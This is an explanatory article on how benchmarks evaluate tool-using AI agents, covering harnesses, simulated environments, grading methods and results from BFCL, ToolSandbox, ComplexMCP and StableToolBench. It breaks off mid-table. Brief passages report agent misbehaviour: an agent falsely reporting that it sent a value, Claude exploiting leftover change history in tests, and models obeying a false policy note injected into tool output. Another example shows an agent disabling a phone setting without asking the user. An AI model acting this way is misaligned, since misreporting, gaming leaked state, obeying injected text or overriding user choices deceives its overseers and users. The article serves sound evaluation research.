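# How benchmarks test tool-using AI agents across files, builds, networks and data

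## What a tool-use benchmark consists of

A tool-using agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly calling software and reading the output. The software may read and write files, compile programs, send requests over a network or extract values from data. A benchmark for such agents is a fixed set of tasks with a method for scoring each attempt. The main difference from an ordinary exam for language models is that the agent's actions change the environment it works in, so a mistake such as deleting a file can affect later steps.

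### One task from start to finish

In a small example task, the instruction is to find last night's backup log, extract the number of failed records, and send it to the status service. The agent has one tool to list a directory, one to read a file, and one to send a web request. The environment is everything these tools act on, and its state is its contents and settings at a given moment. In the starting state, the directory contains three logs, two of them decoys from earlier nights, and a small web service has an empty table. A line in the newest log gives the number of failed records as 1,284.

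The harness is the program that connects the model to the tools. It sends the model the instruction and a description of each tool. The model replies with a tool call to list the log directory, and the harness runs it and sends back the file names. The model then makes a call to read the newest file, finds the number in the text, and makes another call to send that number in a web request. Once the service confirms, the model writes a closing message and the loop ends. Because the model only produces text and the harness carries out every action, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to the vocabulary of such tests, treats the agent under evaluation as the harness and the model together.

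The harness also enforces limits, such as 20 tool calls, ten minutes and a fixed amount of memory, and these affect scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested one Claude model with one harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six resource settings. The model scored 6 percentage points higher with no resource cap than with the strictest one. Extra memory mainly prevented crashes up to about three times the recommended allocation. Beyond that, it let the agent solve tasks with more memory-intensive methods, such as installing large libraries.

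Last comes the verifier, the code that decides whether the agent did the task. Here it would look in the service's table for exactly one new record with the value 1284, and compare the log directory with its starting contents. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, write the same parts as a formula for Thinkingbox, their benchmark of 507 business tasks. A task is

x = (b₀, g, T, U, C)

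where b₀ is the starting state, g the user's goal, T the tools, U a simulated user who answers the agent's questions, and C a list of hidden checks. Each check gives 0 or 1 and the score is their product, so a single failed check fails the task.

Many recent benchmarks offer their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets agents discover and call tools on separate servers. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024. By July 2026, when MCP's fifth specification came out, developers were downloading its software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

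### Four families of tools

The log task uses file tools, data parsing and a network call. Build tools are the fourth family. The four families differ in what they change, how they fail, and whether anyone can undo the result. The official Model Context Protocol blog (2026) describes hints that draw similar distinctions. A tool's author can declare whether the tool only reads, whether its changes destroy anything, whether repeating the same call is safe, and whether it reaches outside its local environment. If the author declares nothing, the standard defaults to the riskiest answer for each.

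File tools change what is on a disk. When they fail, they tend to fail immediately, with a clear message such as "no such file" or "permission denied". Nearly any change can be reversed with a backup copy, but without one an overwritten file is lost.

Build tools (compilers, package installers and the scripts that drive them) change the installed software and leave caches and half-finished output behind. Their failures appear late. For example, a compilation can run for ten minutes and then stop over a missing function because of a library version the agent picked in the first minute. Undoing a build mostly means wiping the directory and starting over, which takes time but loses little.

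Network calls can change data on somebody else's computer. When a request to create a record times out, the agent cannot tell whether the service never received the request or created the record but the reply was lost, so a retry may create a second record. Some services let the agent cancel an action, but it cannot take back an email it has sent.

Data parsing usually affects only the agent's intermediate work, but its mistakes can still cause harm because they typically produce no error message. For example, a parser might read the comma in "1,284" as the end of a field and return 1. If the agent sends that number in its next network call, the mistake may be impossible to correct.

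A single average hides these differences. Suppose a benchmark has 60 file tasks, 20 network tasks and 20 build tasks, and an agent solves 90%, 50% and 30% of them. It solves 54 + 10 + 6 = 70 tasks, for a score of 70%. An agent that solves 70% of the tasks in every family gets the same score, but it solves more than twice as many build tasks, which matters to anyone who needs software compiled. The mix of tasks also affects how much each improvement raises the score. Going from 90% to 100% on file tasks adds six points, the same as going from 30% to 60% on build tasks. Parsing has no separate score because it happens inside other tasks, so a parsing failure counts against the family that task belongs to.

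### What stands in for the live system

The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives cost, safety, privacy and the impossibility of repeating a real situation as the reasons researchers build substitutes for real environments. There are five options, ranging from a real environment to an entirely invented one.

| Environment | Realism | Repeatability | Cost | Safety |
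|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live system | Complete | Poor; data and load change between runs | Little to build; fees and rate limits on every run | Real accounts and data at risk |
| Real software in a container | High for local software; outside services missing | Good, if versions and resources stay fixed | Preparing the image, then computing time | Damage normally stays in the container |
| Hand-written mock | As good as the imitation | Exact after a reset | Much programming, then almost free | No real effects |
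| Recorded responses | Genuine, but only for calls that someone recorded | Exact for those calls | One round of recording, later refreshes | No real effects during replay |
| LLM simulator | Plausible for any call; state often wrong | Replies can vary | Little programming; a model call per tool call | No real effects |

Running the log task against a company's actual status service would be the most faithful test, but probably a bad idea. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) notes that live production tools limit the rate of requests, put real customer data at risk of unintended changes, and often have no separate copy for testing. Its benchmark instead uses a language model to write the responses of 281 tools. Live tests are still useful, most obviously for an agent that can only read data. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation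 Target* (2026) argues that a fair comparison needs matched conditions rather than identical runs, and counts repeated live runs in pairs as one form of control.

A container is an isolated, resettable copy of an operating system in which real software runs. A compiler inside it gives its real error messages, so containers are well suited to file and build tasks. Resetting the container is as important as running real software. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (2025) lists files, processes, credentials and altered tools as things that can otherwise leak from one task into the next. Leaks can also give the agent an unfair advantage, as Anthropic saw in some internal tests where Claude read the history of code changes left by earlier attempts.

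The container doesn't include outside services, so the status service needs a stand-in. A mock is hand-written code that imitates a tool and keeps its own state. A mock with one table and one address that accepts a number takes an afternoon to write, but Gmail is much harder to imitate. Li, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *ClawsBench*, wrote mocks of Gmail, Slack and three other office services, each with its own database. They compared the mocks' replies with request-and-response pairs from real accounts and found 11 recurring kinds of bug in the mocks, which they fixed, and 65 quirks of the real interfaces. If a benchmark's builders skip this comparison, such bugs presumably affect its scores.

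A benchmark can avoid imitating a service by calling the real one once, storing its responses and replaying them. However, an agent may make a call that is not in the store. *GroupTravelBench* (2026), a travel-planning benchmark, treats such misses as unavoidable because agents word the same argument in slightly different ways. Its software retrieves the eight most similar stored calls, and a language model uses them to simulate a response. *Firefly* (2026) also uses a model to answer calls that nearly match stored ones. Of the responses that reached its agent, 78.9% were byte-for-byte copies of real output. Calls that resembled nothing in the store returned tool errors, so an agent could get an error where the real service would not have produced one.

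Replaying stored tool results also fails when tools can change files or other state. If an agent reads a file, edits it and reads it again, the result stored from the first read is out of date. *TVCACHE* (2026), a system for speeding up agent training, reuses a stored result only when both the current call and the calls before it match, ignoring earlier calls known not to change the state. Otherwise it runs the tools.

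An LLM simulator is a language model that writes the response a real tool would have given, so it can answer any call. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliable such simulators are by giving seven models the current state, a tool call and the tool's source code, and having them predict the reply and the new state. The models correctly left the state alone in 97% to 100% of cases where the call changed nothing, but got the whole new state right in only 10% to 23% of cases where it changed something. Checking only the reply would often miss these errors. On calls that changed three or more values, four of the models gave a reply that exactly matched the real one in 50% to 64% of the cases where they got the state wrong. Some errors were unavoidable, since no model can predict a timestamp that comes from the clock, and the main comparison was run with extended reasoning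 switched off. Even so, simulators look much safer for tools that look things up than for tools that write.

### Three ways of grading

The simplest grader compares the agent's calls with a reference list and needs no working environment. The first tests of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard used this method. On the log task, it might require one call to list, one to read and one to send, and it would then fail an agent that found the number by searching all three logs at once. Anthropic found such checks too rigid because agents regularly take valid routes that the designers did not foresee. Matching can also be too lenient. Mohammadi, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* that checking a call's syntax can miss an invented parameter value.

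Checking only the final state ignores how the agent reached it. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), an influential test of customer-service agents, compares the database at the end of a conversation with the one correct database. Tasks are slow to write because every instruction has to allow exactly one outcome. The check also misses policy violations that don't affect the final data. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass even if it breaks the shop's policy by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm.

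Judging the answer means checking the agent's final message by string comparison, with a second language model, or with a human grader. This is the right method when the user only wants an answer, such as the number in the log. The message is weak evidence of an action, because an agent can report that it sent the number when the service's table is empty. String comparison can also reject acceptable answers. On CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, one grader rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench rose from 42% to 95% after the grading and tasks were fixed and the model was run in a less restrictive harness.

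### One try, any try, every try

The same agent can solve a task in the morning and fail it in the afternoon, so benchmarks report three different rates. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced with τ-bench, is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the estimates are

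pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a.

If an agent has an 80% chance of solving a task on each independent try, its chance of solving it on all four tries is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Its chance of solving it at least once in four tries is 1 − 0.2⁴, or about 99.8%. A programmer who can test four candidate patches and keep the one that works cares about the chance of at least one success, while a bank whose agent moves money cares about the chance that every try succeeds.

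This arithmetic holds for a single task but not for a benchmark's average. An agent that always solves 80 tasks out of 100 and never the other 20 has a pass@1 and a pass^4 of 80%. Real results lie between that case and one where every task has the same chance of success. On Thinkingbox, where each model made 20 attempts per task, Li and colleagues measured a pass@1 of 66.50% for Claude Opus 5. If every task had carried that same chance, Opus 5 would have solved about 0.03% of the tasks all 20 times. It solved 47.53% of them all 20 times, so its failures are concentrated in particular tasks. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.35% of the tasks at least once but only 10.93% every time, so it is much more erratic than its pass@1 of 51.70% suggests.

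Even pass@1 takes several runs to estimate reliably. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each of their agent set-ups ten times on the same 500 programming tasks. The best and worst runs of a set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the set-up. A two-point lead based on one run of each agent is therefore weak evidence that one agent is better.

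### Where state errors come from

An agent sees the environment's state only through what its tools return. A state error is a mismatch between the actual state and the state the agent assumes or needs. Suppose that, in the log task, the call to read last night's log returns "no such file". The agent may have caused this itself two steps earlier by moving the new log into an archive folder along with the old ones. A precondition may be unmet because the backup program compresses its logs and nobody has unpacked this one yet. Or the file may be where it should be and the reading tool may have a fault.

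All three cases produce the same message but need different remedies. If the agent made a mistake, it has to find out what it changed and undo it. If a precondition is unmet, the agent has to complete the missing step first or use different arguments. In τ-bench, for example, a payment method that is not in the customer's profile produces the error "payment not found", and repeating the same call will never help. If the tool is faulty, repeating the call may work, as may using another tool that reads the same file.

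Faults also differ in whether they are visible to the agent. An explicit fault produces a signal such as an error message, while a silent fault looks like success. For example, the reading tool returns only the first half of the log, with nothing visibly wrong, and the agent mistakes an earlier subtotal for the final count. A fault can also cause the state error. If the status service stores the number but its confirmation gets lost, the agent believes the table is empty when it already contains a record.

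Some benchmark builders cause faults on purpose, which is called fault injection, because waiting for them to happen by chance gives few cases and no fair comparison. Mohammadi and colleagues mention API errors and empty responses as typical injected failures, and suggest measuring the share that the agent handles properly. An agent handles a failure properly, or recovers, if it still reaches the correct result or correctly reports that it can't be reached. A verifier that checks only the final state cannot distinguish between an agent that recovered and one that took another route and never met the fault, so the harness also has to log whether the fault occurred.

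## Simulated file systems and device settings: the Berkeley leaderboard and ToolSandbox

An easy way to test file tools is to keep the files in the test program's memory. When the agent sends a command such as mv, Python code edits a data structure and returns a reply without changing anything on a real disk. The best-known benchmark of this kind is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley launched in February 2024. Its first version compared single tool calls with reference calls. Version 3 came out in September 2024, according to G-REPA's *Gorilla*, a copy of the project's code page. It added conversations in which a call can change the state that later calls depend on.

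Each file task starts from a small directory tree. The agent gets functions named after Unix commands, including cd, ls, find, grep, cp, mv, sort and wc. Seven other simulated systems imitate a trading account, a travel agency, a car's controls, a messaging app, Twitter, a support-ticket system and a calculator. Many tasks combine two systems, for example by requiring the agent to search some files and then send a message.

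### One file task, turn by turn

One BFCL task starts with an empty folder called Lectures. The user asks the agent to create Notes2023.txt there, then dictates a line of text. Suppose the line is "Revise sorting before Friday", and the user then asks the agent to count the words and rename the file.

| User's request | Agent's call | State after the call |
|---|---|---|
| Create Notes2023.txt in Lectures | cd to Lectures | Lectures is the current folder and is still empty |
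| | touch Notes2023.txt | Lectures contains an empty Notes2023.txt |
| Write the line into it | echo the line into the file | Notes2023.txt contains the line |
| Count the words | wc, which returns 4 | No change |
| Rename the file Week1.txt | mv Notes2023.txt to Week1.txt | Lectures contains only Week1.txt, with the same line |

BFCL checks the state at the end of every turn, according to EvalScope, an open-source evaluation tool that includes the benchmark. The grader replays a reference solution on a second copy of the starting file tree and compares the result with the agent's tree. After the first turn, both trees must contain an empty Notes2023.txt, whether or not the agent listed the folder first.

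The word count changes nothing, so the state check alone would pass an agent that ignored the request. A response check covers such cases by looking for the calls that the user's request needed. Zhong, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *RC-GRPO*, trained small models on BFCL and put the two checks into one formula:

R = R_state · R_action

R_state is 1 if the state matches the reference exactly. R_action is 1 if every essential call in the reference solution appears in the run with the right parameters. In the example, the run must include the wc call. Extra calls don't lower either score as long as they don't change the state.

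Checking after every turn catches mistakes that a final check would miss. If the agent deletes the notes in the second turn and rewrites them in the fourth, the final file tree can look perfect. However, checking every turn grades recovery harshly. An agent that misspells the file name can fix it before the turn ends, but if it notices one turn later, it has already failed the task, even though a real user would probably be satisfied.

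### A missing function, a missing detail and too much data

BFCL also has three harder variants of its multi-turn tasks. Each has 200 tasks, as many as the base version, according to EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*.

In the missing-function variant, the benchmark withholds a function that the task needs and supplies it in a later turn. An agent without mv should tell the user that it can't rename the file, and then rename it once mv becomes available. This tests whether the agent can recognize that it can't proceed, report the problem, and resume later. The task's author has to make sure that the remaining functions can't complete the task, since an agent can also rename a file with cp and rm.

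In the missing-parameter variant, the environment works normally, but the user leaves out a necessary detail, such as the new file name, and gives it in the next message. The agent should ask for it. If it guesses, it changes the state in a way the reference solution does not.

The long-context variant fills the environment with irrelevant files or records. Prompts average about 808 characters in both this variant and the base version, so the extra material reaches the agent through the tools' output. The agent has to pick out the relevant files or records, which tests attention more than recovery. None of the three variants tests what an agent does when a tool breaks.

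### Web search in version 4

Version 4, which the Berkeley team announced on 17 July 2025, added web search, memory and sensitivity to output formats. The memory part has 155 tasks for each of three ways of storing facts. The web-search part has 200 tasks, and in half of them the search results include short extracts from the pages. Without these extracts, the agent has to open pages to learn much. The searches can run through SerpAPI, a commercial service that returns results from real search engines, so this part of BFCL uses a live environment.

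One question asks for the richest billionaire, as of April 2025, from the country that produces the world's most expensive tea. The agent must identify the tea (Da Hong Pao), then the country (China), then the person. The dataset gives Zhang Yiming as the final answer but lists Zhong Shanshan as the answer to the last step. Fixing one correct answer to a question about the live web is hard even when the question includes a date.

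According to the project's announcement, the web-search part tests error recovery, among other abilities. If a page fails to load or a search finds nothing relevant, the agent has to reword the query or find the fact elsewhere. But the task list has no separate category for such failures, so the accuracy score doesn't show how well an agent recovers from them.

### Scores by category

Web search and memory together make up 40% of version 4's overall score and multi-turn tasks make up 30%, according to *BFCL* on LLM Reference, a site that tracks benchmark results. The remaining 30% covers single calls and recognizing when no function fits. On 26 October 2026, the site listed 56 model variants with overall scores from 7.2 to 77.5. The summary scores should be read with caution because the software counts any category that wasn't run as zero, according to the project's installation guide, *Berkeley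 Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*.

Zhong and colleagues report scores on each multi-turn variant for five models from late 2025 and a small model they trained. Their validation set has 80 tasks, and the table converts their percentages to numbers of tasks. Each of Claude Opus 4.5's percentages on the three harder variants fits the number of tasks in a different column, so they appear to have printed these scores in the wrong columns. The table lists them in the columns they fit.

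| Model | Base (18 tasks) | Missing function (17) | Missing parameter (22) | Long context (23) | All 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 11 | 13 | 15 | 61% |
| GLM-4.7 | 10 | 10 | 12 | 15 | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 10 | 13 | 15 | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 | 11 | 8 | 14 | 54% |
| GPT-5.2 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 15 | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on BFCL | 14 | 15 | 18 | 21 | 85% |

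Each column has about 20 tasks, so one task is worth around five points, and most of the gaps between the five large models could be noise. Gemini 3 Pro's result on missing parameters may be an exception. Qwen2.5-7B, in the last row, is a small model that solved only 9 of the 80 tasks before training. Zhong and colleagues trained it partly on BFCL's own reference solutions, and it then beat every large model. A high score can therefore come from familiarity with these eight mocks and may not carry over to a real file system.

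LLM Stats, another tracking site, lists a score of 76.8% for MiniMax M2.5 on the multi-turn tasks (*BFCL_v3_MultiTurn*), but this isn't comparable with the scores on 80 tasks.

The software between model and benchmark can also lose correct calls. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026) replayed 100 saved responses to single-turn BFCL tasks and recovered tool calls from 97 of them, and 92 of the 100 passed BFCL's official check. Multi-turn runs can't be rescored this way, because if a lost call had gone through, the environment would have returned a different result and the model would have written something else from then on.

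### Settings that block other tools: ToolSandbox

In BFCL's missing-function and missing-parameter variants, the agent has to wait for something it lacks. ToolSandbox (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024), an earlier benchmark from Apple, includes tasks where the agent has the functions and parameters it needs but a phone setting is wrong. The benchmark has 34 tools for a simulated phone and 1,032 test scenarios. Sending a message requires cellular service, searching for a stock price requires Wi-Fi, and finding the phone's position requires location service. The agent can't turn on any of these while the phone is in low-battery mode. A language model plays the user and can answer the agent's questions. This simulated user made mistakes in about 8% of conversations.

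Suppose the user wants to text a friend that dinner is at seven, but cellular service is off and low-battery mode is on. The agent looks up the friend's number and tries to send the message, but the tool returns a connection error. It then tries to turn on cellular service but gets a permission error because low-battery mode blocks the change. So it turns off low-battery mode, turns on cellular service and resends the message successfully. The phone's final state differs from its starting state in three ways: low-battery mode is off, cellular service is on, and the database contains one new message.

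The agent had to track two unfinished tasks while working on a third, and the models of 2024 often failed to do this. In one run, GPT-4 turned off low-battery mode and then requested the phone's location again without first turning on location service.

Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2025), in *TOOLSANDBOX*, the later conference version, object that grading against one fixed sequence leaves an agent no room to correct errors. Their alternative is a set of milestones, events that must happen at some point in the run. If only cellular service is off, the messaging task has four:

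1. The cellular setting changes to on.
2. The agent looks up the contact with the right arguments, before or after milestone 1.
3. The agent calls the messaging tool with the right arguments, after milestones 1 and 2.
4. The database contains the message, with exactly the right number and roughly the right text, after milestone 3.

The grader rates how well each moment in the run matches each milestone, from 0 to 1. It then pairs moments with milestones in the required order so that the average rating is as high as possible. An agent that looks up the contact and turns on cellular service but never resends the message reaches two milestones and scores (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.5. Its failed first attempt doesn't count towards milestone 3 because it came too early. A pass-or-fail check would give this agent the same zero as one that stopped at the first error.

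Lu and colleagues also define events that must not occur, which they call minefields. The final score is

score = S₊ × 1[S₋ = 0]

where S₊ is the average match with the milestones and S₋ the match with the minefields. The bracket equals 1 if no minefield matched and 0 otherwise, so one forbidden event wipes out the whole score. In one task the agent needs the current time but has no tool that provides it. Calling the tool that computes the difference between two times is a minefield, since the agent would have to invent one of them. GPT-4 did exactly that and scored 0.

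GPT-4o had the highest average score of the 2024 models, at 73.0 out of 100. On the 192 scenarios that depend on a setting, GPT-4 scored 69.2, while the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 82.6. Lu and colleagues attribute this reversal to the larger models' tendency to send several calls at once, such as turning on Wi-Fi and retrying the search that needed it. ToolSandbox always makes such a pair fail, as if the search had arrived first.

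The scenarios that lack a necessary tool produced another odd ranking. Mistral 7B scored 76.8 on them and GPT-4o scored 42.0, although Mistral 7B scored only 29.8 overall. Mistral 7B often failed to call tools at all, so it rarely triggered a minefield. A high score on these scenarios therefore means little unless the agent can also complete the others.

### Seven connected applications: ComplexMCP

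*ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends these preconditions from phone settings to whole applications. It has mock applications for messaging, shopping, weather, flights, stocks and news, plus a small operating system that gives them all the same clock. To send one message, the agent may first have to speed up the network, find the recipient's ID, unblock the recipient and ask for extra privileges. The 47 tasks don't specify which tools to use, and the hardest need more than 60 tool calls.

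The benchmark has 315 tools. Just over 150 belong to the seven applications that have a lasting state, and slightly more than 150 belong to eight other servers, which handle jobs such as arithmetic and unit conversion and store nothing between calls. The paper's abstract incorrectly attributes more than 300 tools to the seven applications, which makes the interdependent part of the benchmark seem about twice as large as it is.

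ComplexMCP draws its starting states at random, but in a repeatable way:

s₀ = Sample(C; PRNG(σ))

C is a large store of invented data, such as users, messages and stock prices, and σ is the seed, a number that fixes the output of the random-number generator PRNG. The seed can determine, for example, whether the shopping cart starts empty or with a banana in it. It also controls tool failures, such as delays and temporary errors, so a researcher can repeat a difficult run under the same conditions.

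The grader compares the state before the run, the correct final state and the agent's final state, one value at a time. T is the number of values that should change, M is the number the agent changed correctly, and M_b is the number it changed but should not have. The completion rate is R_c = M / T, and the misbehaving rate is R_b = M_b / T. A run succeeds only if R_c = 1 and R_b = 0.

Suppose the user wants to buy milk and the agent checks out without looking at the cart, so it buys the banana as well. If we count only stock levels and the account balance, two values should change. The agent gets the milk stock right but the balance wrong, so R_c = 1/2. It also changes the banana stock, so R_b = 1/2.

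| | Success | Completion rate | Misbehaving rate | Valid calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human volunteers | 93.6% | 97.7% | 0.8% | 10.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.3% | 85.8% | 4.4% | 10.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44.7% | 81.2% | 7.4% | 9.4 |
| GLM-4.7 | 42.6% | 72.1% | 10.9% | 9.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 41.8% | 75.5% | 7.4% | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 19.1% | 24.6% | 1.4% | 2.6 |

These models date from 2025, so current agents probably do better, but the gap between completion and success is still informative. Gemini 3 Flash made about 86% of the required changes but got everything right in only 26 of the 47 tasks. According to Li and colleagues, the most widespread kind of mistake is to assume that the environment starts out empty and skip the call that would show otherwise, as when an agent doesn't check whether a shopping cart already contains items.

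Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 failed differently, often treating a temporary tool error as final and politely giving up. Its average of 2.6 valid calls per task is consistent with this. Its low misbehaving rate is not evidence that it was careful, because an agent that stops early has little chance to damage anything.

Hidden preconditions also cause failures when the agent is shown only the tools that resemble the user's request, a common way to save money. This selection can leave out a tool the task requires. For example, a request to send a message doesn't resemble a tool that speeds up the network. With only the 30 closest matches, Gemini 3 Flash's success rate fell from 55.3% to 13.5%. Letting the agent search for more tools as it worked raised the rate to 36.9%.

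One weakness of ComplexMCP as a test of recovery is that its results table gives no recovery rate for the failures deliberately built into the benchmark. A single column counts every well-formed call that failed, including the agent's own mistakes, such as looking up a user who doesn't exist.

### What an in-memory file system leaves out

A file in BFCL's tree has a type and some text but no owner or permissions, so an agent never has to work out why it can read a file but not change it. RetryRealistic, covered in a later section, uses real file permissions.

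Only the agent changes the file tree in BFCL, so the benchmark doesn't penalize an agent for never checking a file twice. On a real computer, a log can grow while the agent reads it, and another program may lock or delete a file between two calls. ComplexMCP penalizes agents that don't check the state at the start, but there too, only the agent's own calls change the state.

The other big simplification is in the error messages. Lu and colleagues deliberately made ToolSandbox's errors informative so that an agent can deduce which setting to change. Real messages can be misleading. For example, Linux can report "No such file or directory" when a program exists but a separate file needed to start it is missing. Success in a simulated file system is good evidence that an agent can choose commands and put them in order, but much weaker evidence that it can diagnose a fault on a real machine.

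### Valid routes and unwanted changes

State checks accept many routes to the same result, but the checks used with them are stricter. In the Lectures task, an agent that printed the file and counted four words itself would give the user the right answer but fail a response check that requires wc. ToolSandbox has a milder version of this problem. An agent that found the friend's number in an old message, without searching the contacts, would miss one of the four milestones. Lu and colleagues admit that defining the required intermediate steps takes deep knowledge of the tools and many rounds of revision.

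As in τ-bench, exact comparison requires tasks with only one acceptable outcome. Li and colleagues say ComplexMCP has only 47 tasks because such tasks take manual work to create.

Unwanted changes are easier to detect if they last. BFCL compares the whole file tree, and ComplexMCP checks every value that should have stayed the same, except for items such as timestamps and random identifiers. ToolSandbox detects a stray change only if the scenario includes a minefield or a milestone that guards the relevant database.

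Like τ-bench, all three can miss an action that doesn't affect the final comparison. Waqas, Golthi and colleagues (2025) measured this with 11 models on BFCL's base tasks in *Assertion-Conditioned Compliance*. They added a false policy note to a tool's output, telling the agent to call a function that the task didn't need. On average, the models called the function in 27.8% of cases. Among tasks that BFCL graded as correct both with and without the note, the rate was still 14.5%. An unneeded call that only reads data is harmless in a simulated service, but in a real one it could expose private records.

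ToolSandbox also rewards some changes that a user might not want. In the messaging example, the agent turned off low-battery mode without asking and lost no points, though the user may have had a good reason to save power. Lu and colleagues list mandatory confirmation among the problems their benchmark doesn't address.

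## Network calls to web services: from ToolBench to simulated APIs

A simulated file system changes only when its code does, but the owner of a web service can change its replies, start charging for it or shut it down. Qin and colleagues accepted that risk in ToolBench, released in 2023, so that they could cover more than 16,000 public APIs, the interfaces through which one program requests data or actions from another. Agents called the APIs live through RapidAPI, an API marketplace, and a language model judged the results.

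### Why nobody could repeat ToolBench's results

Months after the release, *StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reran four of the original set-ups. These tested ChatGPT and ToolLLaMA, a model trained for ToolBench, each with a single chain of steps and with depth-first search, which lets the agent go back and try another branch. All four pass rates were noticeably lower than the published ones.

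Dead services were one cause. Guo and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write calls to ToolBench's APIs, and only 44.4% of the calls succeeded. Most of the others failed because the API was unavailable, and some because they lacked authorization. The share of dead services was a little lower than the 55.6% failure rate, because some calls failed due to faulty local copies of the documentation. To test whether broken tools affect scores, the team made 10%, 20% and 50% of the working tools return a failure message, and pass rates dropped sharply.

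The grading was unstable too. ToolBench had GPT-3.5 decide whether each task was solvable. If it judged a task unsolvable, the agent passed whatever it answered, and chance settled many of the uncertain cases. Guo and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 as the agent on the same 200 tasks, three times with each method:

| Method | Answers judged solved | Tasks judged unsolvable | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single chain | 16–20 | 23–40 | 31.5–37.5% |
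| Depth-first search | 17–22 | 54–68 | 46.5–55.0% |

Depth-first search solved hardly any more tasks, though it seems to raise the score here by about 17 points. Most of that gain came from the judge declaring more of the same 200 tasks unsolvable.

StableToolBench fixes the list of solvable tasks in advance. GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro and Claude 2 voted on all 1,100 test tasks, and Guo and colleagues kept the 765 that the vote classed as solvable. An agent's score now depends only on its answers, which GPT-4 Turbo grades. This makes the scores steadier, but they can still be wrong. On a sample of 100 tasks, the three models' solvability labels matched human labels 71% to 82% of the time, so the list probably still contains some impossible tasks. GPT-4 Turbo's grades on 50 answers matched human labels 74% of the time, compared with 68% for GPT-3.5.

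### StableToolBench's virtual server

The other part of the fix is a server between the agent and the APIs. When the agent requests tomorrow's forecast for Oslo, for example, the request goes to this server instead of directly to a weather API.

1. The server looks for a recorded response to the same API with the same arguments, and returns it if there is one.
2. If there is no recording, the server calls the real API and passes on any successful response.
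3. If the real API fails, GPT-4 Turbo writes a response, using the API's documentation and up to five recorded calls as examples.

The server records the results of steps 2 and 3, so the next agent that asks about Oslo gets the same forecast, even if it was invented.

With this server in place, disabling half of the working tools no longer changed scores by more than the usual variation between runs. Switching the simulator between two versions of GPT-4 Turbo and two randomness settings changed an agent's score by 1 to 4 points.

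How often an agent's calls go to the simulator depends on how closely they resemble earlier calls. When Guo and colleagues tested the store, it held about 165,000 responses. It had a recording for about 97% of calls from models whose earlier runs had helped to fill it, and for 76% to 91% of calls from newer models. An earlier version with 92% of these entries covered only about 35% of calls. The last 8% raised coverage this much presumably because they came from the same agents working on the same tasks. A very different agent would probably rely on the simulator much more.

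### When a recorded response is the wrong one

StableToolBench looks up a recorded response by the API and its arguments, regardless of what the agent did earlier. As with stored file reads, the response can therefore be out of date once the agent has changed something. *Chronicle* (2026), a system for replaying agent runs, treats replay as faithful if a tool's output depends only on the recorded input. This excludes tools that read a clock or a database.

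Replaying responses in their original order is worse, because an agent may make its calls in a different order. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) gives the example of an agent that fetches an insurance-style policy record and then a submission, when the recorded run fetched the submission first. Neither call changes anything, but the agent receives the submission when it asks for the policy. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) adds that a benchmark needs an explicit rule for calls with no matching recording.

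*Firefly* rejects calls that differ too much from its recorded ones, and it includes only servers that keep no state between calls. It rejected 34.7% of the 124,765 calls made by a small model and its trained versions. It bases each task on recorded calls, so the recordings always contain at least one route to the answer.

### MirrorAPI: training a model to imitate APIs

The simulator in StableToolBench was a general-purpose model working from documentation and a few examples. In *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) instead trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to simulate APIs. They had language models write realistic requests, sent these to live APIs and recorded the responses. The model learned to produce each response from the request and the documentation.

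The training set has 95,272 request-response pairs from 7,437 APIs, including some that GPT-4o generated to cover rarely represented APIs. About 10,000 of the recorded calls had failed because of bad parameters, and the team kept these so that the model would learn to reject invalid requests. They removed responses that contradicted the documentation, so the simulator probably follows the documentation more closely than the real services do.

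Guo and colleagues tested fidelity on 600 calls, half of them to APIs absent from the training set. Their measures included BLEU, which scores the overlap in word sequences between the simulated and real responses on a scale of 0 to 100, and a GPT-4o rating, from 1 to 10, of how well the response fits the documentation and the request. The table compares MirrorAPI with GPT-4o used as an untrained simulator.

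| Test calls | BLEU, MirrorAPI | BLEU, GPT-4o | Rating, MirrorAPI | Rating, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known APIs, many training examples | 74.2 | 10.0 | 8.76 | 4.58 |
| Known APIs, medium number | 80.0 | 12.4 | 8.63 | 4.76 |
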